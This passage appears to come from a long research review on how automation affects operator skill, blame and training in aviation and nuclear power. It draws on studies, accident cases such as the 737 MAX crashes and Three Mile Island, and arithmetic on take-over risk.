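If automation weakens operators, more automation should presumably make it harder for them to take over. What researchers call the degree of automation rises as a machine goes from collecting information to analysing it, recommending an action and carrying the action out. It also rises with how much the machine does without the operator's approval.

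*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better as long as the machine worked, and their workload tended to be lower. But when the machine failed, they performed worse, and they knew less about what was going on. These drawbacks were most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

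In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in realistic settings and did not find it.

One possible explanation is expertise. Participants in laboratory experiments have often only recently learned a simplified task, so most of what they know about the system comes from operating it during the experiment. If a machine operates it for them, they have little other knowledge to rely on. Professionals have years of experience and know which displays to check first. The setting may also matter. In a real control room, colleagues, alarms and procedures help an operator catch up, and automating one job leaves the crew with many others that keep them involved.

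The trade-off may also exist but go undetected because realistic studies are too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups, or about 34 in total if everyone works under both conditions. Few simulator studies can recruit that many professionals. Realistic scenarios also vary more than laboratory tasks, which makes an effect harder to detect. Failing to find the trade-off is therefore weaker evidence against it than clearly showing that professionals take over equally well at every degree of automation.

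Pilots can do worse when they share the work with a machine than when they do it all themselves. Casner and colleagues had their 747 pilots break off a landing and climb away, which is a busy moment in any flight. With the autopilot off but the flight director and automatic thrust on, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets. With everything off, they missed 2 of 32.

We can't learn much about lost skill from these experiments because they last only hours or days. That is long enough for people to lose track of what a system is doing but far too short for a professional to forget how to run it. Operators who take over well after an afternoon of heavy automation might do so because they learned the job before the automation arrived. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is therefore good news about awareness, at least for experienced crews. To measure how skills decay, researchers would have to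 randomly assign professional operators to different degrees of automation, keep them there for months or years, and then test them on the same failures.

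## Does loss of skill lead to more automation, and does that make systems less safe?

Loss of skill would be a more serious problem if it fed on itself. Ashwin Parameswaran, who writes the Macroresilience blog, argues that it does. He starts from a remark by the psychologist Duncan, which Reason quotes in *Human Error*: the more reliable a plant is, the less its operators practise intervening, and the harder the interventions that remain. Parameswaran turns this into a loop, the deskilling spiral:

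1. Reliable automation leaves operators with little practice.
2. When they do have to take over, they often do it badly.
3. People put the accident down to human error.
4. Engineers add more automation and more safeguards.
5. Operators practise even less, and the loop starts again.

If he is right, automation causes some of the errors that people use to justify it.

### Less practice and worse take-overs

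Airliners fit the beginning of the loop well. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), pilots on average fly by hand for a small part of each flight, usually just take-off and landing. The extra pilots on long flights may get even less practice. Some conditions almost never arise in service. Macroresilience quotes a US Airways instructor as saying that none of the airline's 17 Airbus A330s had ever been in alternate law, the mode in which the pilots of Flight 447 stalled their A330.

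However, an operator's practice depends on how often they take over, and one operator can supervise many machines. Steve Waldman, commenting on Parameswaran's essay, suggested that a pilot responsible for 50 drones would have to override them frequently. Parameswaran replied that nobody can actively watch that many, but that the arrangement might work if the drones alerted the pilot when they needed intervention. Operators therefore lose the most practice when each machine has its own crew, as airliners do.

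There is less evidence that take-overs go badly as a result. In accident and incident reports, the FAA sees a pattern of pilots making manual flying errors in abnormal situations because of weak cognitive skills. But such reports mostly leave out take-overs that went well, and abnormal situations would cause more errors even among pilots who flew by hand every day. The thirteen other crews that lost their speed readings in cruise all kept their aircraft within safe limits.

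### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on an operator who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver glancing down just before the impact, and press coverage soon focused on her. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver.

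Two months later, accident investigators described two problems outside her control. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

Rules and standards can also shift blame onto the operator. Elish points out that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

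Elish's argument rests on press coverage and official reports of a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are probably most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Sometimes they deserve part of the blame. The Uber driver's job, for example, was to watch the road.

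### From blame to more automation

Human error has been an argument for automation. Elish quotes an aviation expert who promised in 1986 that the computers on the new Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

Low skill can also favour automation even when nobody blames a pilot. Airbus's computers enforce limits that pilots cannot completely override, whereas Boeing's let pilots exceed them. When pilots asked for an override switch, Airbus answered that they would need training to use it and that there was no data to base that training on. Parameswaran thinks Boeing's approach may work better for experts, but Airbus's almost certainly works better for novices. A manufacturer that expects pilots to be less skilled therefore has a good reason to restrict them more.

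But people who blame operators often recommend something other than automation. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet one of its central recommendations was to give more attention to how well control rooms suit their operators. Airlines likewise responded to crew errors by introducing crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work. It became standard practice in the 1980s, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

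Automation also spreads for reasons that have little to do with accidents. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an Embraer system billed as the first automated take-off system for commercial passenger jets. The proposed conditions deal with how much runway the aircraft needs. If airlines adopt such systems, pilots will lose practice in one of the two phases they still normally fly by hand. Their skills might decline, but this would be a spiral only if the decline led to further automation.

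### The next generation of operators

Parameswaran argues that organisations keep choosing automation, even if it weakens operators, because the harm comes late. Experts are often the most eager to automate the routine parts of their own work, and they can still handle the difficult cases with their old skills. The weakness appears only when successors without those skills take over, a problem Bainbridge had also noted. In finance, for example, traders who spent years with simple pricing models can usually sense when a complex one is malfunctioning, but a newcomer who has only used the complex model may not.

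Parameswaran argues that by then, going back to the old system would be dangerous because the successors can't operate it either. Adding more automation always looks better than giving more work to operators whose skills have weakened.

The delay could last decades. Suppose operators work for 35 years and retire at an even rate. Ten years after a plant is automated, 71 percent of them will still have experience of the old system, falling to 43 percent after 20 years and zero after 35. A study in the first decade would mostly test people who had learned to do the job by hand.

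Parameswaran supports the generational claim with examples but no data. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2013), similarly warned that the new generation of pilots may lack basic flying skills when automation fails. To test this, researchers would have to compare how pilots trained before the automation arrived and pilots trained after it handle the same failures, allowing for differences in age and experience. The study of 16 Boeing 747 pilots can't answer the question because all of them had learned the older method of navigation early in their careers.

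Flight 447 is only weak evidence for this. Elish notes that the two copilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, while the captain had flown a wider range of aircraft. But the captain didn't identify the stall either, although he returned to the cockpit late and faced confusing instrument readings.

### Can pilots get the practice back?

In another essay, Parameswaran calls an orderly retreat from automation almost impossible. Aviation regulators have instead tried to restore manual practice while keeping the automation.

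In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In 2017 it issued another alert urging more practice to reduce loss-of-control accidents, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA: Manual Flying Skills Still Lacking*.

The FAA's more specific guidance of November 2022, which the agency lists as active, encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially entire flights. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the time of day. The FAA advises airlines against blanket bans, such as a ban on flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

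This guidance is not binding, but US rules require airlines to train pilots in some manual tasks, including flying without reliable airspeed and recovering from a stall.

The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about manual flying. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in normal flights. But EASA wants airlines to assess conditions carefully before pilots practise with passengers on board, and it contrasts this with the FAA's openness to extensive manual flying. It also recommends monitoring flight data to see how much precision pilots lose when they fly by hand. EASA decided the problem did not justify a compulsory directive, and its records show no later bulletin replacing this one.

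These measures suggest that the choice is less stark than Parameswaran makes it. Pilots can practise in simulators or on quiet flights and still use the autopilot when they are busy. But advice doesn't ensure that pilots get this practice. Twelve years after its first bulletin, EASA reported that airline policies still ranged from encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation to requiring them to use it at all times except take-off and landing. Flying a working aircraft by hand also gives pilots only limited preparation for diagnosing failures.

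### Fewer take-overs can outweigh worse ones

Even if operators become steadily worse at taking over, the whole system can become safer because they have to do it less often.

In an invented example, the pilots of a large fleet take over 100 times a year. They mishandle 1 percent of these take-overs, and each mistake causes an accident:

100 × 0.01 = 1 accident a year

Better automation then reduces the number of take-overs to 5, but the pilots now mishandle 10 percent of them:

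5 × 0.10 = 0.5 accidents a year

Each take-over has become ten times as dangerous, yet the number of accidents has halved.

More generally, let n₁ and n₂ be the number of take-overs before and after the change, and p₁ and p₂ the chance of mishandling one. Accidents increase only if

p₂/p₁ > n₁/n₂

Take-overs fell by a factor of 20 in the example, so the chance of mishandling one would have to rise more than 20-fold, to above 20 percent, for the change to make flying more dangerous.

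The pilots in this example may not have lost any skill. Suppose 5 of the original 100 take-overs were hard, with a 10 percent chance of an accident, and the other 95 were easy, with a chance of about 0.53 percent. Each group would lead to about half an accident a year. If automation removed all the easy cases, the pilots would still mishandle 10 percent of the hard ones. Someone who looked only at the overall failure rate would wrongly conclude that the pilots had become ten times worse.

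Accidents halved in the example, but total harm still increases if the average accident becomes more than twice as severe. If an accident used to kill 50 people and now kills 150, expected deaths rise from 50 to 75 a year. This could happen if safeguards stop small failures but let hidden faults build up. Automation can also cause new accidents, as MCAS did, and more than half an extra accident a year would outweigh the gain.

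### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus divides airliners into four generations and publishes fatal accident rates for each, averaged over ten years:

| Aircraft generation | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Early jets, with dials and simple autopilots | 1952 | 2.45 |
| More elaborate autopilots and automatic thrust | 1964 | 1.11 |
| Electronic displays and navigation computers | 1980 | 0.14 |
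| Fly-by-wire, with computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 1988 | 0.04 |

The rates for the two newest generations, 0.14 and 0.04, cover the ten years to 2025. The rates for the older two are the last that Airbus gives, and they come from earlier periods when flying was more dangerous for many reasons. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two newest generations.

Airbus has a commercial interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79 percent of all fly-by-wire flights in 2025. Some of its classifications also favor the result. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX in the older of the two generations, so the MCAS crashes do not affect the fly-by-wire rate. It also leaves out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The airline association IATA includes that crash and counted eight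 fatal accidents in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), whereas Airbus counted three.

These choices matter because there are few fatal accidents to count. Fly-by-wire aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, and at most ten times that over the decade, so a rate of 0.04 means fewer than ten fatal accidents. But the choices don't explain the whole difference. Even if these aircraft made only 100 million flights, adding the 787 crash and both MAX crashes would raise their rate to about 0.07, still half that of the previous generation.

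The gap could have causes other than automation. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved older-generation aircraft, but two were carrying cargo and the third collided with a military helicopter. Airlines may use older aircraft for different work, on different routes. Airbus attributes safer flying partly to regulation, training and safety culture.

Loss-of-control accidents are better evidence, because fly-by-wire limits are meant to prevent them and weak flying skills should make them more common. In Airbus's *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 91 percent lower in fly-by-wire aircraft than in the previous generation, with none in the last decade. However, Airbus's definition excludes accidents caused primarily by a system failure, so it may miss some cases in which a system failed and the crew then made mistakes when taking over.

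The same figures are relevant to the generational claim. Pilots who started their careers when the A320 entered service in 1988 are now close to retirement, so many of their successors have flown only highly automated airliners. If these newer pilots were much more dangerous, loss-of-control accidents should have become more common. They haven't, although the computers may be preventing accidents that weaker pilots would otherwise have had.

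### Close to full automation

Parameswaran accepts that systems have so far become vastly better while human performance has suffered. He expects this to reverse as automation approaches perfection. The invented fleet shows how that could happen:

| Take-overs a year | Chance of mishandling one | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
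| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

When take-overs fall from 5 to 2, accidents increase because the chance of mishandling one triples. But that chance can't exceed 100 percent, so once operators fail every time, any further reduction in take-overs makes the system safer. Parameswaran agrees that deskilling would be only a temporary problem if engineers achieved perfect automation, but he worries that they may never achieve it. A system could then remain for decades at the stage where operators are rarely needed but usually fail when they are.

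Airline accident rates show no sign of such a reversal, but a moderate one would be hard to detect. With 21 million flights a year, a rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights means less than one annually. If the rate doubled, it would take about ten years of flights to have a good chance of telling the increase from bad luck.

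## Where does training by rules and procedures fall short?

Operators who rarely take over from the automation must get most of their practice in training, which is mostly rule-based. A rule helps only if someone anticipated the situation and the operator recognises it when it occurs, so an operator who knows every procedure can still fail.

Bainbridge thought it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on them for intelligence. Designers count on the operator to notice where a procedure doesn't fit and work out what to do, but practice in following steps doesn't teach this. A simulator can't include unknown faults. Even when engineers have predicted a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if it has never happened, so trainees could end up rehearsing the wrong response.

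Bainbridge saw a use for drill, suggesting that heavily practised manual responses can "buy time" when a failure leaves too little time for thought. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, which an airline can pay for. It also requires enough understanding of possible failures to be sure that the responses cover every category, and nobody can be sure of that.

### How many situations can rules cover?

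In a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, call if-then checklists useful but argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to list. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each of which either works or doesn't. There are 100 single failures, but the number of possible pairs is

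100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

There are 161,700 possible sets of three. For twelve simultaneous malfunctions, the number at Davis-Besse, there are about a million billion.

These numbers exaggerate the problem, because most combinations will never occur and operators can often deal with several faults one at a time, as the crew of Qantas Flight 32 did for most of their time. A combination needs its own procedure only when the faults interact, for example when the remedy for one makes another worse. The crew had to consider such an interaction when they decided not to pump fuel through a system that might have been leaking.

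Hopf-Weichel and colleagues classified military flying emergencies in 1979 by how far anyone could script the response. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, summarise the scheme:

| Emergency | What the pilot perceives | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Clear, reliable signs of a single malfunction | Recognise it and carry out a practised response |
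| Partly predictable | Ambiguous signs, or several malfunctions | Judge which procedures apply |
| Unpredictable | Complex and possibly misleading signs | Combine knowledge of several systems to find a response |

Rule-based training works very well for predictable emergencies but helps less with others, so its value depends on how often each kind occurs. Burian and Barshi examined this in 2003 using 107 reports that US flight crews had filed about abnormal events and emergencies. Pilots successfully handled situations they had trained well for, but their training covered only a few of the situations that came up. Crews handled the event well in only 25 of the 107 reports. This figure can't be treated as a success rate, because reporting is voluntary and pilots may be more inclined to file a report when something has gone wrong.

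Observers on ordinary airline flights give a more favourable picture. According to Chandra and colleagues, malfunctions posed some threat to control of the flight path on 20 percent of these flights. That is equivalent to 200,000 per million flights, whereas Airbus counts at most 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for the two newest generations of airliner. Many of the malfunctions must have been minor, but crews trained mainly by rules evidently cope with nearly all of them.

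### When a familiar emergency looks different

Pilots can fail to apply a rule they know well. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a simulator test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots by Casner, Geven and Williams. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in training. When the same emergencies occurred in ways that differed from the usual exercise, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

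*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All three are standard parts of airline training. The pilots had just responded correctly, so they clearly knew what to do. Their difficulty must have been in recognising the emergency or recalling the response under pressure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the altered emergencies both came as a surprise and looked different, and either could have slowed the pilots down.

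Pilots can fail to recognise a problem even when they aren't frightened or short of time. In a 2005 experiment that Chandra and colleagues describe, Au sat 16 Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of their cockpit. He told them he was designing new alerts, so they had no reason to revise beforehand. He described a normal flight, then mentioned signs of one of five failures, none of which has its own warning light. The pilots had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the procedure. They also left steps out, added steps or did them in the wrong order. However, the poster lacked the sounds and movements that might help a pilot in a real aircraft.

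Some of these errors may reflect too little rule-based training. Au reports that airline pilots study memory items, the emergency steps they must know by heart, only before their checks, which come every 6 or 12 months. The military pilots in the 1979 study reviewed theirs at least three times a month and took a monthly test, and those who failed could lose permission to fly. The number of memory items also varies. Burian found from 1 to 87 at 11 airlines and other operators.

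Written procedures can reduce how much operators have to remember. In a 1997 experiment, Hamman compared crews who had a short reference checklist with crews who worked from memory. The checklist crews made fewer errors and got better marks from instructors, but took longer.

Sometimes a crew abandons procedures that would have helped, as in an accident Burian studied. The crew had a fire on board and 18 minutes to prepare for an emergency landing. They completed the first checklist's memory items correctly, but then worked from memory without consulting the checklists for emergency descent and evacuation. One crew member also chose a branch of a checklist without asking the captain. As a result, nobody prepared the aircraft for depressurisation, which delayed the evacuation.

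### The same stall, with and without warning

EASA warns that startled or surprised pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. To measure the effect of surprise, Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, the same emergency with and without warning (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017).

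The pilots had a briefing on how to recover from a stall, then practised eight recoveries in a simulator, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last recovery until they got it right. Every pilot then faced the same new stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose without the pilots' knowledge.

In one condition, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would occur when they passed a landmark. In the other, they said the stall exercises were over and the next part was about illusions of movement. Just before this stall, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale next to the throttles, which drew attention away from the flight displays. About half the pilots had the surprise condition first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

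The researchers checked four parts of the recommended recovery:

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when warned (of 20) | Pilots who met the standard when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough, and avoid a second stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

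Together, the pilots met 46 of 80 standards when warned and 20 of 80 when surprised. No pilot did better when surprised. The pilots had refreshed their knowledge of the procedure shortly beforehand, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference.

But every pilot recovered, and none came close to the aircraft's safety limits. The surprised pilots lost only about 190 feet more on average, in a recovery that took some 1,500 feet even with a warning. Surprise greatly affected how closely pilots followed the procedure but had little effect on the outcome. The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, but part of that delay must come from looking away from the displays.

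The pilots also scored low when they were warned, which suggests that they had not fully mastered the procedure. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that thorough training might have protected the pilots from the effects of surprise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surprise disrupts a pilot's use of a recently refreshed rule, but it doesn't show how much surprise would disrupt the use of one practised for years.

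### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a response depends on recognising a fault. The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and electric motors tilt it to keep the aircraft balanced. Boeing expected pilots to handle an MCAS malfunction with the procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when it shouldn't. The procedure includes switching off those motors and turning a wheel in the cockpit to move the stabiliser by hand.

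There were reasons to doubt that pilots would respond quickly to a runaway stabiliser. It was one of the five failures in Au's poster experiment, thirteen years before the first crash. One airline's procedure for this failure on an earlier 737 had ten memory items, whereas the FAA now advises a limit of three. In a 1997 study, Beringer and Harris gave private and other non-airline pilots a runaway trim failure in a light-aircraft simulator. The pilots took about 10 seconds on average to do anything, and about another 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that stopped the movement. Only 3 of 25 chose the best sequence of actions.

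FAA guidance on testing autopilots allows three seconds between recognising a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent and acting on it. Beringer and Harris's 10 seconds also included the time it took to notice the failure, so most of the delay can occur before the three-second allowance begins.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Bali to Jakarta encountered the MCAS fault and the warnings it set off. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so they could not have diagnosed the cause, but they did not need to because the procedure works whatever is moving the stabiliser.

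The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Flight 610, with the same fault. The captain repeatedly used the switches on his control column to bring the nose back up, but neither pilot switched off the electric trim. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the runaway stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did switch off the electric trim. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from turning the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

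The two Lion Air flights are about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents provide, although the extra pilot may have made the difference. They show that a simple rule can save an aircraft even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the crew recognises when to use it. The Ethiopian crew did recognise this, but had trouble with a later step. More knowledge of how the trim worked might have helped both crews that crashed. But before the first accident, no airline could have taught its pilots about MCAS, because Boeing hadn't described it.

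### Teaching the steps or teaching the system

The 737 crews differed in too many ways to allow a comparison of types of training. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) compared rule-based and system-knowledge training directly, using a computer simulation of a spacecraft's air supply. In the simulation, automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and the operator steps in when something fails.

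The researchers randomly assigned 25 people, mostly engineering and science students, to one of two kinds of training, each lasting about six hours. Both groups practised the same faults and had the same fault-finding guide. Instructors told the procedure group to follow the guide and did not explain how the parts of the system affected each other, even when trainees asked. They asked the system group to predict what each fault would do and then explain the result.

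The test included faults the participants had practised, new faults of a similar type, and failures that also disabled the relevant control panel and the repair function. In one of these failures, the cabin's cooler and temperature controls both stopped working. An operator could still cool the cabin by letting in liquid nitrogen, but had to work out that this would lower the temperature. Of the 25 participants, 17 took a second test eight months later, with no practice in between.

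The researchers measured how much of the time conditions in the cabin were outside the safe limits. The figures cover the 17 people who took both tests:

| Fault | Procedure group, first test | System group, first test | Procedure group, after 8 months | System group, after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| New but similar | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Control panel failure | 13.3% | 12.4% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

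The procedure group did better on practised faults at first, and the system group did better on unfamiliar ones, as critics of rule-based training would predict, but these differences were not statistically significant. With only ten people in one group and seven in the other, the analyses had at best about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

The system group understood the control panel failures better, scoring 2.6 on a six-point measure in the first test, compared with 0.7 for the procedure group. But this helped them very little in dealing with those failures. Sauer and colleagues found that the system group switched more controls to manual than they could manage, and sometimes intervened when they didn't need to. The researchers suspect overconfidence but did not measure it. People who understand a system may be more willing to experiment with it, which is risky in a real plant.

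The effect of training by procedures seemed to fade more over time. After eight months, the procedure group needed 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92, while the system group's time hardly changed (109 and 113 seconds). The procedure group's diagnoses remained about as accurate, possibly because its members spent the extra time looking things up in the guide.

A later paper, *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007), supports both sides more clearly. Participants used the same simulation for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour. The system-trained group did better at the main task, controlling the cabin, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. The procedure-trained group did better at less important tasks that required them to manage their attention, and noise disturbed them less.

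Operators in the simulation also had less important tasks, such as writing down the oxygen tank level every three minutes. In the 2000 paper, the system group missed 31 percent of these records during control panel failures, compared with about 9 percent for the procedure group. Reasoning takes more attention than following a procedure, so an operator working out one fault may miss the first sign of another.

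These two papers should not count as independent evidence. The 2000 paper uses the quiet first hour of a three-hour session that also had noise in the middle, so both probably describe the same experiment. The 2007 result may be clearer because it draws on more of the data.

Older studies that Sauer and colleagues cite disagree. Crossman and Cooke (1974) and Shepherd and colleagues (1977) found that people who learned procedures did as well as those who learned how the system worked, and sometimes better, even on new faults. Patrick and Haines (1988), however, found that people who learned diagnostic rules did worse on new faults than people who were told how the components worked. The type of rule probably matters. A general rule, such as checking the flow on each side of a valve, can help with a fault that nobody has practised, whereas a list of steps for one particular leak can't.

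A small aviation experiment supports teaching concepts as well as steps. In *Effects of Conceptual Training and Procedural Training* (2013), Dattel, Kossuth and colleagues taught private pilots to fly holding patterns, the loops in which aircraft wait for permission to continue. One group studied the procedure twice. The other studied it once and spent the rest of the time learning the reasons behind it. The pilots then flew a typical pattern and an unusual one in a simulator while answering questions about their situation.

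Pilots who had studied only the procedure took 2.3 seconds to answer during the typical pattern and 5.6 during the unusual one. Those who had also learned the reasons took 4.5 and 2.5 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the study had usable data from at most 16 pilots, and answering questions quickly isn't the same as flying well. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.007, which is inconsistent with its F-value of 4.79, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.05. This is weak evidence, though it fits the 2007 result.

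### Procedures that don't need a diagnosis

Nuclear engineers made rules depend less on recognising the fault. Before the Three Mile Island accident, most emergency procedures were for specific events. The crew had to diagnose the event, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak from the reactor, and then open the procedure for it. If they got the diagnosis wrong, they could follow every step correctly and make matters worse. After the accident, US regulators required plants to improve these procedures, and the industry wrote new ones based on symptoms.

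A symptom-based procedure starts from what the plant must keep doing to stay safe. In reactors designed by Westinghouse, for example, the crew regularly checks six safety functions in order of priority:

1. The nuclear reaction has stopped.
2. Water is cooling the core.
3. The steam generators are removing heat.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is intact.
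6. The reactor system holds the right amount of water.

For each function, the crew answers a few yes-or-no questions from instrument readings. To check heat removal, they first ask whether at least one steam generator has enough water. If not, they ask whether enough water is flowing in. If it isn't, they must act at once to restore the flow, trying one source of water after another. If all of these fail, they turn to the direct form of cooling that the Davis-Besse shift supervisor was reluctant to use. They can follow all of these steps without knowing why the water stopped.

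This greatly reduces the number of situations the rules have to cover. Thousands of combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies can stop the water, but they all lead to the same few readings and the same first actions. The crew can protect the core while somebody else looks for the cause.

A rule of this kind would have helped at Three Mile Island. The operators were misled by the pressurizer level and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water while the stuck relief valve was letting water out. Later procedures require crews to keep the emergency water running unless several conditions are met, including that the coolant is safely below its boiling point. The operators could have checked this from temperature and pressure without knowing that the valve was stuck.

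The procedure for unreliable airspeed treats a symptom, so it works whether ice, insects or a computer fault has spoiled the readings. The runaway stabiliser procedure also treats a symptom, but the 737 pilots had to pick that symptom out from many others.

Symptom-based procedures still depend on accurate readings. The Davis-Besse crew had a symptom-based rule for starting direct cooling, but they didn't realize its condition had been met because they couldn't read the steam generator level accurately enough. At Fukushima, the tsunami cut off power to many instruments as well as to the pumps.

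Procedures also depend on working equipment. A procedure can list several sources of water, but if they all fail, the crew has to find another. The assistant shift supervisor at Davis-Besse did this when he turned to the start-up pump.

A crew can protect a safety function for hours without dealing with the cause of the problem. Suppose a pipe leaks reactor water into a building outside the containment. The emergency pumps can keep the core covered, but the leaking water doesn't collect where the pumps can reuse it, so their supply tank empties. Somebody has to find the leak and stop it before the tank runs dry.

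Roth, Mumaw and Lewis used a leak of this kind in a study for the NRC, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). Crews from two nuclear plants, up to 11 from each, worked through versions of this accident and of a loss of heat removal in 38 runs on their training simulators. The crews had detailed written procedures of the newer type, but these did not fully cover what happened. In a number of runs, crews dealt with the gaps by forming their own explanation of the situation and planning a response based on it.

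The researchers chose these emergencies because they were hard, so we can't tell from the results how often real crews meet such gaps. They also didn't compare crews with different training. But professional operators using procedures that engineers had rewritten with Three Mile Island in mind still sometimes needed to work out for themselves what was wrong.

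## What training helps with failures nobody has foreseen?

Nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault, so training can help with one only through transfer, when people apply what they learned to a task or fault they did not train for.

Training can transfer to unforeseen failures because a new cause often has familiar effects, which is also why symptom-based procedures work. For example, a pilot whose aircraft has an unheard-of kind of wing damage still has to balance the forces on it. Training therefore has to teach what many faults have in common.

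### Practising the same faults in different ways

A pilot who practises the same engine failure ten times, always on the left and at the same moment, may learn only to push the right pedal. Pushing it makes things worse when the right engine fails. If the side, the timing and the wind change every time, only the principle stays the same, so the pilot is more likely to learn it. Mixing different kinds of failure also makes the pilot choose between responses. If the instructor doesn't announce the failure, the pilot has to identify it too.

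Researchers in the Netherlands made all these changes at once in a simulator experiment with 20 working airline pilots. They divided the pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three to keep the groups' experience similar. The simulated aircraft was a light twin-engine propeller plane, which few of the pilots knew well.

Both groups flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with an engine failure, and four with a rudder failure. The control group knew what would fail and how to respond, finished one kind of run before starting the next, and mostly repeated identical runs. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. Its runs came in pairs that alternated between the three kinds, and the timing, wind and side of the failure varied. After the first run of each pair, the instructor explained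 the fault and the response.

The principle behind all the runs was how to manage uneven thrust. When one engine fails, the other turns and rolls the aircraft towards the dead side. The pilot resists with the rudder and the ailerons (the hinged surfaces on the wings), but the force they produce depends on the square of the airspeed. The aircraft normally flew around the airfield at 130 knots. At 80 knots, the control surfaces produce only

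(80 / 130)² ≈ 0.38

or 38 percent of that force, while the good engine pushes as hard as before. Below about 80 knots, the pilot can't hold the aircraft straight with that engine at full power. A pilot who gets too slow will naturally add power, which is exactly the wrong thing to do here.

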